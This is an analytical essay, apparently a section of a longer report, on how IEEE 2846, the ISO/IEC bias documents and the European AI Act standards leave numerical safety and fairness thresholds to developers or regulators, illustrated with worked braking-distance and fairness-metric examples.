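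A configurable consent setting would let the same software work in countries with different rules. It would also need a default, which the manufacturer would probably choose.

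## IEEE 2846: a driving-safety standard that leaves its numbers open

Developers of self-driving cars also have to choose settings that affect other people. Before a car can follow another down a motorway, for instance, they must decide how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the assumptions of this kind that developers have to make, but leaves the numbers to regulators or the developers themselves.

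### What developers have to assume

Human drivers make assumptions about how other people will behave. If they allowed for every pedestrian on the pavement to leap into the road, traffic would stop. IEEE 2846 covers the "safety-related models" in an automated vehicle, such as a rule for keeping a safe distance or a program that checks each planned movement. It requires these models to take into account a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users could reasonably be expected to behave. The scope on the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, excludes errors of perception and prediction, so the standard does little to protect a cyclist whom the car's cameras fail to detect.

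The table gives examples from an overview of the near-final draft by IEEE (2022).

| Driving situation | Limits to assume for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving with a vehicle behind | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| Meeting a pedestrian who is crossing | Speed, rate of turning, response time |

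Every limit in the draft is a symbol without a number. A developer must assume some maximum braking for the vehicle ahead, but one company can choose 6 m/s² and another 8. The group defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but didn't specify what rate is high enough.

The group also reviewed 30 technical documents for realistic values. For pedestrians at junctions, it found average speeds between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that assumed any pedestrian might run that fast would have to drive very slowly, while assuming only an average walking speed would leave it unprepared for a child chasing a ball. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits from recorded traffic for four situations.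 But recordings can only show how often people exceed a limit, so someone still has to decide what frequency is acceptable.

### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model that uses such assumptions. It comes from Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that develops driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

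d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The terms are:

- d, the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the weakest braking the rear car will then apply
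- b_max, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still speeding up. The third is the rear car's braking distance. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31 metres before it brakes and 128 metres while braking, a total of 159 metres. The front car travels 56 metres before stopping, so the safe gap is about 103 metres. If the designers assume instead that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it travels 75 metres and the safe gap shrinks to 84 metres.

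Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following their rules will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

### Who gains from a shorter gap

The 19-metre difference between the two settings matters on a busy road. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly the safe distance, a lane could carry about 1,000 cars an hour with the longer gap and 1,200 with the shorter one. With the shorter gap, passengers would lose less time in traffic, and a robotaxi company could sell more trips.

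Suppose the rear car is 84 metres behind and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² after all. In the worst case, the rear car needs 159 metres to stop and has only about 140, so it hits the stationary car at roughly 44 km/h. This requires bad luck, since a rear car that braked at 6 m/s² instead of 4 would stop in time, but a large fleet will meet many rare situations. The people in the front car bear part of this risk though they didn't choose the setting, and they may not know that a computer is driving the car behind them.

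A very cautious setting has drawbacks too. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would keep 159 metres away from every car ahead, as if that car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such defensive driving would block traffic and confuse human drivers.

In this example, the rear car's braking affects the gap more than the assumption about the front car does. If the designers could count on the rear car to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would fall from 103 metres to 60. But harder braking is rougher on passengers and gives the next car back less time to react.

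### How the standard got smaller

IEEE originally planned a more ambitious standard. Intel announced the project in December 2019, and the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reposted the announcement as *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*. It described a complete mathematical model of how a vehicle should make decisions, together with a test method. The model would start from RSS, and local governments would be able to adjust it. IEEE expected to publish a first version within a year.

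The group first met on 30 January 2020, according to IEEE's *working group materials*. By that summer, according to a status report (IEEE, 2020), it had revised its project request and was working on a minimum set of assumptions, with methods for checking that developers used them and an example model. The next report gave a publication target of the end of 2021 (IEEE, 2021). The standard came out on 22 April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), just under 27 months after the first meeting. The work took far longer than the planned year, but less than half the time IEEE took over its ethics standard, IEEE 7000.

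Narrowing the project probably helped, because it removed an obvious commercial fight. RSS belonged to Intel's subsidiary, while Nvidia, another member, had a rival model called Safety Force Field. A list of assumptions that any model can use favours neither company. Their rivalry is the kind of distributional conflict that Simcoe studied at the IETF, and it has little to do with how much danger is acceptable.

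It is less clear that leaving out the numbers saved time. The original plan already allowed governments to adjust the model, so the group may never have tried to agree on fixed values. Its next two projects also left the values open, and both ran late. IEEE (2023) expected to finish them in early 2024. IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and checking values, came out in April 2025, according to IEEE (2025). The other project, an amendment covering more driving situations, came out in May 2026, and IEEE (2026) still planned to reissue it in its formal version that summer.

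In *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview with the IEEE's standards arm, the group's chair, Jack Weast of Intel, gave a reason for leaving the numbers open. He compared them to speed limits, which governments set to represent acceptable risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had likewise argued in 2017 that regulation should determine the values.

The members did settle one question about values. About 30 organisations accepted that some risk was tolerable, without agreeing on how much. Some people in the industry had argued that only perfect safety was acceptable, but Weast said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group "had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety". A perfectly safe car might have to drive at 5 mph, or not at all.

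### Which numbers regulators have set

In January 2022 the group knew of only two regulations that gave relevant numbers. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That assumption would lengthen the gap in the example to 114 metres.

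The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, added several more that August. An automated vehicle must avoid hitting the vehicle in front even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. This would normally rule out the 6 m/s² assumption, since most modern cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. When an automated vehicle turns into the path of traffic that has priority, it may assume that the traffic will slow down at up to 3 m/s² after a 1.5-second reaction time.

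On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. That is 1.4 metres per second, slightly below the average walking speeds in the IEEE group's review. If someone crosses faster and the vehicle can't avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. Because the rule states the 5 km/h figure, critics can see it and argue that it is too low.

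Manufacturers may depart from the EU's numbers if they document their own assumptions, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and support this with data from the road. These documents go to the approval authority, so the public may never see them. The Commission suggested an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but let manufacturers use other measures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought society would demand one death per billion hours, a hundred times stricter.

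The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles followed on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). A Japanese official explained that the drafts relied less on strict pass marks than on monitoring and on a "safety case", the manufacturer's own argument that the vehicle is safe, according to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach leaves manufacturers to make much of the choice that Weast wanted regulators to make. China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

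### Whether the numbers should stay open

Differences in road conditions and customs are good reasons not to fix one number for the whole world. A car on ice can't brake at anything close to 4 m/s², so a b_min that is safe in summer could lead to a fatal crash in winter. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that where RSS should draw the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

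The working group also had a weak claim to decide for everyone how much danger to accept. By May 2026 it had only eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Uber and Nvidia. Regulators sometimes attended as observers. These companies know a lot about braking, but they also profit from cars that move quickly through traffic. Many people would rather have a government make that decision.

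However, differences between roads don't justify leaving the values out, because the group could have published one range for dry roads and another for ice. Weast's comparison with speed limits also works against omitting them, because a public authority sets each road's limit and posts it on a sign. Where no regulator has set a maximum braking value, developers choose their own, and nothing in the standard's published scope requires them to disclose it. The displacement claim fits those places well, but it fits the EU less well because the main numbers there are public.

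Consumers can't rely on IEEE 2846 alone to make safety "consistent across brands and regions", as Weast also hoped they could. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that IEEE set no procedure for assessing conformity, and that conforming vehicles may still be unsafe when they meet each other. In the earlier example, the rear car's developer could have followed the standard and still underestimated how hard the car ahead would brake.

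Even without numbers, the standard gives regulators and crash investigators a list of things to ask about. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) says the standard stresses that developers should make their assumptions explicit. After a crash, an investigator can ask what braking the designers expected from the car ahead. The answer may be harder to find if the driving software was trained on data, because it may not contain a specific number for this unless the developer has added a separate safety check.

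IEEE could have required developers to publish their values while leaving each company and government free to choose its own, so its members wouldn't have had to agree on a single number. Some companies might still have objected, because a published assumption that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² would be awkward to defend in court after a crash in which it had braked at 8 m/s².

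## How ISO and IEC define bias without settling fairness

IEEE 2846 leaves developers to decide how hard the car ahead might brake. ISO and IEC similarly leave people who build AI systems for lending, hiring or diagnosis to decide how differently a system may treat two groups before the difference becomes unfair. The two organisations' joint committee on AI has published four documents relevant to that decision.

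| Document | Purpose | Published |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Explains bias and ways to measure it | 5 November 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Defines general AI terms | July 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation | 18 December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Sets requirements for reducing unwanted bias | 31 October 2024 |

The first is a technical report, which gives information and contains no requirements. The last is a technical specification, a format that ISO uses when experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard.

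### Bias as any systematic difference

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment includes perceiving something or making a prediction about it. By this definition every useful classifier is biased, because a system that treated everything alike would put everything in the same class.

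*Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) traces the old, neutral sense of "bias" to a French word for a slant and to the game of bowls, where a biased ball has extra weight on one side that makes it curve. ISO/IEC's general vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses the same definition of bias. The European standards bodies adopted that vocabulary unchanged in 2023, which obliges the national bodies of 34 countries to adopt it too.

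ISO and IEC define bias neutrally, so they need a second term for the harmful cases, which they call "unwanted bias". In the technical report's introduction, bias is unwanted if it is not part of the system's objectives. Taken literally, this definition lets whoever sets the objectives decide which differences are a problem.

ISO/IEC declined to define fairness because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature", noting that ideas of fairness vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. But two pages earlier they describe it as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and doesn't result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. That description won't resolve many disputes, because people who call a system unfair are often objecting to an established norm.

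Two examples in the technical report show that bias is not the same as unfairness. A university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but this can be fair. Rejecting every applicant would be unbiased, but qualified applicants are unlikely to consider it fair.

The technical report isn't entirely neutral, however. It lists as a "positive effect" of bias something many people would call unfair: a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for that gender's past underrepresentation in a profession.

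### Why metrics conflict

The technical report describes several fairness metrics, each of which compares a different rate between groups. Suppose a tax office uses AI to choose which returns to audit. Half of group A's returns contain errors, but only a fifth of group B's do. The system seems to work equally well for both groups, since in each it finds 80 per cent of the returns with errors, and 80 per cent of its audits turn up an error (its precision). The counts for 1,000 returns from each group are as follows.

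| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Errors found (80 per cent of these) | 400 | 160 |
| Audits (errors found ÷ 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Audits of correct returns | 100 | 40 |
| All correct returns | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face an audit as a person in group B who did the same. In general, if p is the share of a group that are true cases, r the share of true cases found and v the precision:

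false-positive rate = r × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The system correctly flags a share r × p of the whole group and raises (1 − v)/v false flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the false-positive rate, which is the rate among people who should not have been flagged. When r and v are the same for both groups, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs, and it is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The false-positive rates can therefore match only if the base rates match, the system raises no false flags, or it finds no true cases.

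Under the technical report's definitions, this system satisfies equality of opportunity because it finds the same share of true cases in both groups. It fails predictive equality, which requires equal false-positive rates, and equalised odds, which requires both conditions. It audits 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it also fails demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group.

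The tax office could equalise the false-positive rates by auditing 160 people with correct returns in group B instead of 40, but then only half of the audits in that group would find errors. Or it could audit fewer people in group A and miss more errors there. The tax office can calculate the effects of each option, but it still has to decide whether wasted audits, missed errors or unequal burdens on honest people matter most.

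ISO/IEC cite a paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who proved that a closely related conflict exists for risk scores. ISO/IEC also accept that stakeholders can have "legitimately conflicting priorities" that no redesign will reconcile. They leave the choice of metric to the developer and say the main challenge is finding the right one for each context.

### How big a gap is acceptable

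A developer also has to decide how far the groups may differ on the chosen metric, a margin that the technical report calls "delta". In the report's first worked example, a lender wants to treat immigrants and other applicants alike. Before testing its system, the lender decides to require demographic parity and equality of opportunity to within 2 percentage points.

The system approves 88 of 100 immigrants and 90 of 100 other applicants. It approves 97.8 per cent of the creditworthy immigrants and 98.9 per cent of the other creditworthy applicants. Both gaps are within the limit, so ISO/IEC conclude that the lender can consider the system unbiased and use it. With a limit of 1 point, the same system would fail both tests. It would also fail a test of false-positive rates, since it approves none of the 10 immigrants who are bad risks but one of the 10 other applicants who are. With only 10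 bad risks in each group, one applicant changes that rate by 10 points, so a real lender would need a much larger sample.

In the second example, a business tests only for demographic parity. Its system approves 70 per cent of each group, so it is unbiased by that metric. But it rejects 15 of the 80 creditworthy immigrants and only 5 of the 70 other creditworthy applicants, so a creditworthy immigrant is more than twice as likely to be refused. ISO/IEC acknowledge that using this system could be "quite controversial" and could expose the business to accusations of discrimination.

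The limit can apply to the difference between two rates, as in these examples, or to their ratio. If an employer hires 2 per cent of the men who apply and 1 per cent of the women, the gap of 1 point passes a 2-point limit, even though women are hired at half the rate of men.

### The four-fifths rule and British law

Under guidelines adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 38 ÷ 50, or 76 per cent, and the employer may have to justify its selection method. Hiring two more women would raise the ratio to 80 per cent. The rule is only a guide, because an employer can defend a test that is necessary for the job, and a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant.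 In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a practice that applies to everyone but puts people of a particular group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act sets no percentage, but it doesn't stop an employer from calculating a ratio. An expert therefore went too far in telling Roberts and Ziosi that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

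The expert was right that passing the American test wouldn't protect a British employer. In *London Underground v Edwards*, decided in 1998 under an earlier law, all 2,023 male train operators could work a new shift pattern, and so could 20 of the 21 women. The women's rate was 95 per cent of the men's, far above the American test's four-fifths threshold, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that London Underground had discriminated against the remaining woman, a single mother.

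A developer who gave women extra points to bring the ratio up to 80 per cent would face a more serious problem. In Britain that would normally be direct discrimination, because the law on recruitment allows an employer to favour an underrepresented group mainly when choosing between equally qualified candidates. In the United States, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex in 1991. The hiring system that ISO/IEC describe as a positive use of bias could therefore be unlawful in both countries.

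### Doubts about standardising fairness

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted whether an international standard could deal with fairness, partly because laws differ. The researchers had chosen their 50 experts to cover as wide a range of views as possible. Some of the experts write standards, and standards-makers have an interest in their own institutions doing the work. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Because of this interest, the researchers also interviewed people in rival organisations, such as business consortia, and people in governments and companies who use standards.

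A sample like this is useful for identifying arguments, but it can't show how common each one is, and the researchers don't report how many people held each view. They asked mainly about large language models, so some of the doubts are specifically about standardising fairness for those models.

Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies are equipped for a subject like fairness. One said the bodies come from a world of measurements, where a committee can specify what a device must look like and how to test it. Fairness raises the issue of "under which circumstances". The same interviewee thought committees tend to settle on a proper procedure instead of resolving the ethical question.

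Others defended more abstract guidance. They agreed that a standards body shouldn't prescribe an ethical position, but thought it could still explain how to look for bias and measure it. Roberts and Ziosi cite the technical report as an example and say it treats bias as a kind of accuracy problem, without dealing directly with fairness. This understates what the report covers, because it has a section on fairness and warns that ordinary measures of statistical error can miss discrimination.

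The defenders are right that a bank in Nairobi and a hospital in Oslo may need different fairness metrics. Both benefit from a clear list of metrics and from advice to choose before seeing the results. But the list and advice help most when someone outside the bank or hospital can check the choice.

Abstract guidance also stays useful longer, though the technical report's metrics fit language models poorly. A hiring system either shortlists someone or doesn't, but a chatbot writes text, and an equal distribution of text is much harder to define. TS 12791 has the same limitation because it covers only systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number. According to AI Standards Hub, its scope is limited to these systems because most of the experts who contributed to the technical report had written about them. The final draft has only a few lines on generative AI, which suggest using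 benchmarks and asking the same question with the demographic details changed.

### What the two newer documents require

TS 12791 turns some of the technical report's advice into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft on which national bodies voted that summer, would require a lender to do roughly the following:

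1. Identify the people whom the system may affect, and the risks that unwanted bias poses to them.
2. Record where the data came from, and test the system on data that represent the people it will assess.
3. Set limits for errors before testing, and justify them in writing.
4. Compare results between groups, and record the reasons for choosing the metrics.
5. Decide whether the differences are within the limits.
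6. Tell "relevant stakeholders" where the system is less correct for some groups, and explain why.

The third step constrains lenders, because one that has written down a limit of 2 points can't quietly raise it to 5 after a bad result. The draft also addresses the common excuse that a lender removed gender from its training data. The lender may still need to collect that information separately to check whether the system treats women differently.

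The lender must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decisions, and those stakeholders must state whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The draft does not specify what should happen if they aren't. It also sets no minimum for any metric or maximum for any gap.

ISO/IEC (2023) had already published the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which goes further in leaving objectives to the organisation. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the full text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Management System*. Under the standard, an organisation sets its own AI objectives and its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It must then assign responsibilities, check its progress and correct failures. Fairness appears in a list of possible objectives, and the guidance explains what to do "if" an organisation chooses it.

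The organisation even chooses its own definition of risk. A note offers the definition in Guide 51, which ties safety to society's current values, as one option. The organisation must still assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, and commit to meeting the requirements that apply to it. But a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for pursuing its objectives, and a customer would have to ask what those objectives are. Roberts and Ziosi found that companies were starting to use this standard, whereas most international AI standards had little uptake.

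### Who can see the choices

Developers make four choices that can decide whether a system passes: which groups to compare, which metric to use, how large a gap to tolerate and which data to test against. The effect of the test data is easy to underestimate. If the tax office estimated its error rates from past audits, and inspectors had checked group A more closely, the 50 per cent figure might partly reflect that closer checking.

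The table shows what the final draft of TS 12791 would require for each choice.

| Choice | What the developer must record | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Risks of unwanted bias to the people affected | No specific duty |
| Metric | Reasons for the choice | No specific duty |
| Tolerated gap | Limits and their justification | No specific duty, though suppliers should tell buyers about their acceptance criteria |
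| Reference data | Sources, selection and how well the data represent people | Data suppliers must tell buyers where data came from, within legal limits |

The duty to tell relevant stakeholders about differences between groups comes closest to public disclosure. Stakeholders include the people a system makes decisions about, so a rejected loan applicant could have a claim to this information. But the developer decides who is relevant, and the duty covers only differences in "functional correctness", which is how well the system gives correct results. In the technical report's first example, the lender's system was right for 98 per cent of the applicants in each group, but its false-positive rate was 0 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for the other. A lender that measured correctness by overall accuracy would have no difference to report.

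ISO/IEC 42001 also requires considerable documentation but is flexible about who can read it. The AI policy must be available to interested parties "as appropriate", and the organisation can share its impact assessment results with parties it defines as relevant.

ISO and IEC left fairness open, so each developer decides it by setting a metric and a tolerance, and the displacement claim is right that the choice moves there. Most of the public can't see that choice, but an auditor who checks the documents can find both the number and the reasons. However, a developer that follows only the technical report doesn't have to write anything down.

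### How long the work took

AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024) dates the start of the specification to 15 February 2022, so the work took 32 months. That is normal for ISO, whose projects run on schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months. The final draft is numbered 12791.2, which suggests that the committee had to revise its text and vote again.

IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias also left bias undefined, yet it took almost eight years, longer than the ISO and IEC project. This suggests that leaving out a contested definition is not enough to make a committee quick. ISO and IEC could build on their own technical report, and a technical specification needs less agreement than a full standard.

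Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees blamed delays on efforts to include more people. Many of the newcomers couldn't attend consistently, so different people kept joining and reopened points the committee had nearly agreed on. Some newcomers also misunderstood the procedures. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Someone who joined the TS 12791 project on its first day would have reached that point in August 2023, just as the project entered the draft stage.

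This partly supports the speed claim, but the researchers don't say whether the reopened points were about values or technical details. A point may also have been nearly settled only because the people who would have objected weren't there. One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Others said that some of these companies place staff on several national committees at once, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote. A committee could probably finish sooner without the newcomers, but the remaining members would then choose the metrics and examples that developers everywhere start from.

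## The European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. These have more legal effect than the ISO and IEC documents on bias, which companies can ignore without breaking any law. A company that follows the European standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover, so leaving a value out of one can change what the Act requires in practice.

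### How the Act hands over the detail

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people for loans. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act mostly doesn't specify what is enough to meet these requirements.

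Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" for products, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail at the Commission's request. For AI, this is the job of JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its experts draft a standard, the public can comment during an "enquiry", and the national standards bodies vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law. It hires consultants to do this for many products, but it is assessing the AI standards itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

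If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. If a provider follows the standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to show where the system falls short. A provider that does not follow the standard has to prove compliance itself. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) concludes that harmonised standards are voluntary in theory but close to obligatory for any company that wants to stay competitive.

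The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four that CEN had kept behind a paywall. Neither ruling gives a standard legal effect before the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

### The choices in Michael Veale's list

Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, went through the Commission's original proposal for the Act and identified judgements that a standards committee would have to make. The table gives one example per article from his *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*.

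| Article | Subject | A choice for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Whether stereotyping counts as a harm, or only effects such as a lost job or loan |
| 10 | Data | Whether to look for bias against combined groups, such as older women, as well as single ones |
| 12 | Logs | How much data to collect about people in order to detect problems later |
| 14 | Human oversight | How unsure a system must be before it warns its user |
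| 15 | Accuracy | Whether bad results for one group should lower the overall score |

The legislators later softened some of the wording. For instance, the proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete", while the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". But the choices in the table remain.

Veale thinks bias gets too much of the attention because it is the most visible example. The assumptions behind the data also matter. A system trained on "past crimes" learns from the crimes that police observed, so a committee has to decide how much evidence a provider needs before treating the two as the same. On oversight, he argues that setting a confidence level is a very value-laden decision for a committee, but that if it leaves the level to providers, it hasn't really produced a standard.

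Even the formula for an overall score can settle such a question. Suppose one face recognition system makes errors for 1 per cent of people in four groups and 6 per cent in a fifth, while a rival makes errors for 2 per cent in all five. Both average 2 per cent across the groups, so a standard that used the average would rate them equally. Dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's would give 6 for the first system and 1 for its rival. Gornet and Maxwell describe this problem in measures published by NIST, the American standards agency, and add that the ratio is unstable. If the first system's error rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.5 for just one group, its ratio would double to 12, although nobody was worse off.

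### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9 contains the hardest choice. A provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The remaining risk, both for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't set an acceptable level or specify who judges it. Since the provider runs the risk management system, it will normally judge first.

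The Act treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. Suppose an ambulance service receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests. At one setting, the software misses 50 of them and sends 2,000 ambulances to people who don't need one. At a more sensitive setting, it misses 20 but sends 8,000 unneeded ambulances. That is 200 more unneeded ambulances for each of the 30 extra cardiac arrests found, and some of those journeys will delay help for a stroke or a car crash.

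The numbers alone don't determine which setting is acceptable, and minimizing one hazard increases the other. An ambulance service can at least compare deaths with deaths, but the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a provider may have to weigh privacy against equal treatment, which have no common unit.

This is close to "tolerable risk" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which also depends on a value judgement. A risk management standard could set numerical limits for particular uses, require providers to set and justify their own criteria, or require them to consult the people at risk.

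### From the request to December 2026

The table gives the main dates. Most of them come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
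| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work, and the quality management draft goes to public enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt that draft as EN 18286:2026 |
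| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes a law postponing the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The citation came 41 months after the original request.

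The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators gave missing standards as one of their reasons. The late standards therefore also delayed legal protection for the people these systems assess.

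On 21 October, European Parliament Research listed all the other requested standards, including those on risk management and bias, as still in development. A provider could therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its handling of risk or biased data. The Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

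### A process standard came first

EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies, assigned responsibilities, and procedures for testing and for correcting faults. "Quality" here means compliance with the Act, as Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The standard applies to every sector and is part of a wider set of standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

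The European Commission ruled out adopting the existing international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because it found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act define risk and in what each management system is for. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation define risk in relation to its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. By rejecting the standard, the Commission refused to let each company decide whose risks count. The CEN and CENELEC committee therefore had to write its own standard, which still came out before any of the others.

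The order probably makes little legal difference for now, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Starting with management also has an advantage, because a company may need a year or more to assign responsibilities and train its staff, and it can begin before it knows the exact tests its products must pass.

Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system from Article 9. Until a harmonised standard covers risk management, a company that follows EN 18286 has to decide for itself which remaining risks are acceptable. By the time that standard arrives, many companies will have chosen their criteria and designed products around them, and they could resist stricter ones.

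A provider of face recognition can't avoid an outside assessment by applying a process standard alone. It can carry out its own conformity assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, for the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy and data. EN 18286 covers the company's management, so it doesn't meet this condition.

Consumers may expect more from EN 18286 than it can deliver. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, welcomed it as bringing "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard will bring those safeguards when a company sets strict criteria. A company with lax criteria could also keep good records, though an authority could then use them to challenge the company.

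### Why the standards are late

Disputes about values may have contributed to the delay, but there is little direct evidence of them. The European Commission reports that when about a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, the main problems were how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A dispute about values could explain the first problem, because a committee that can't agree on a number may write something vague instead, but the Commission didn't specify whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest case of a value question creating extra work, yet it affected the standard that was finished first.

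The timetable is a better-documented cause. The first deadline gave the committee 23 months for about ten subjects, while ISO allows 18 to 36 months for a single project. The committee began work in 2021 but didn't have the final text of the Act until July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. The updated request came after the first deadline and only about two months before the second.

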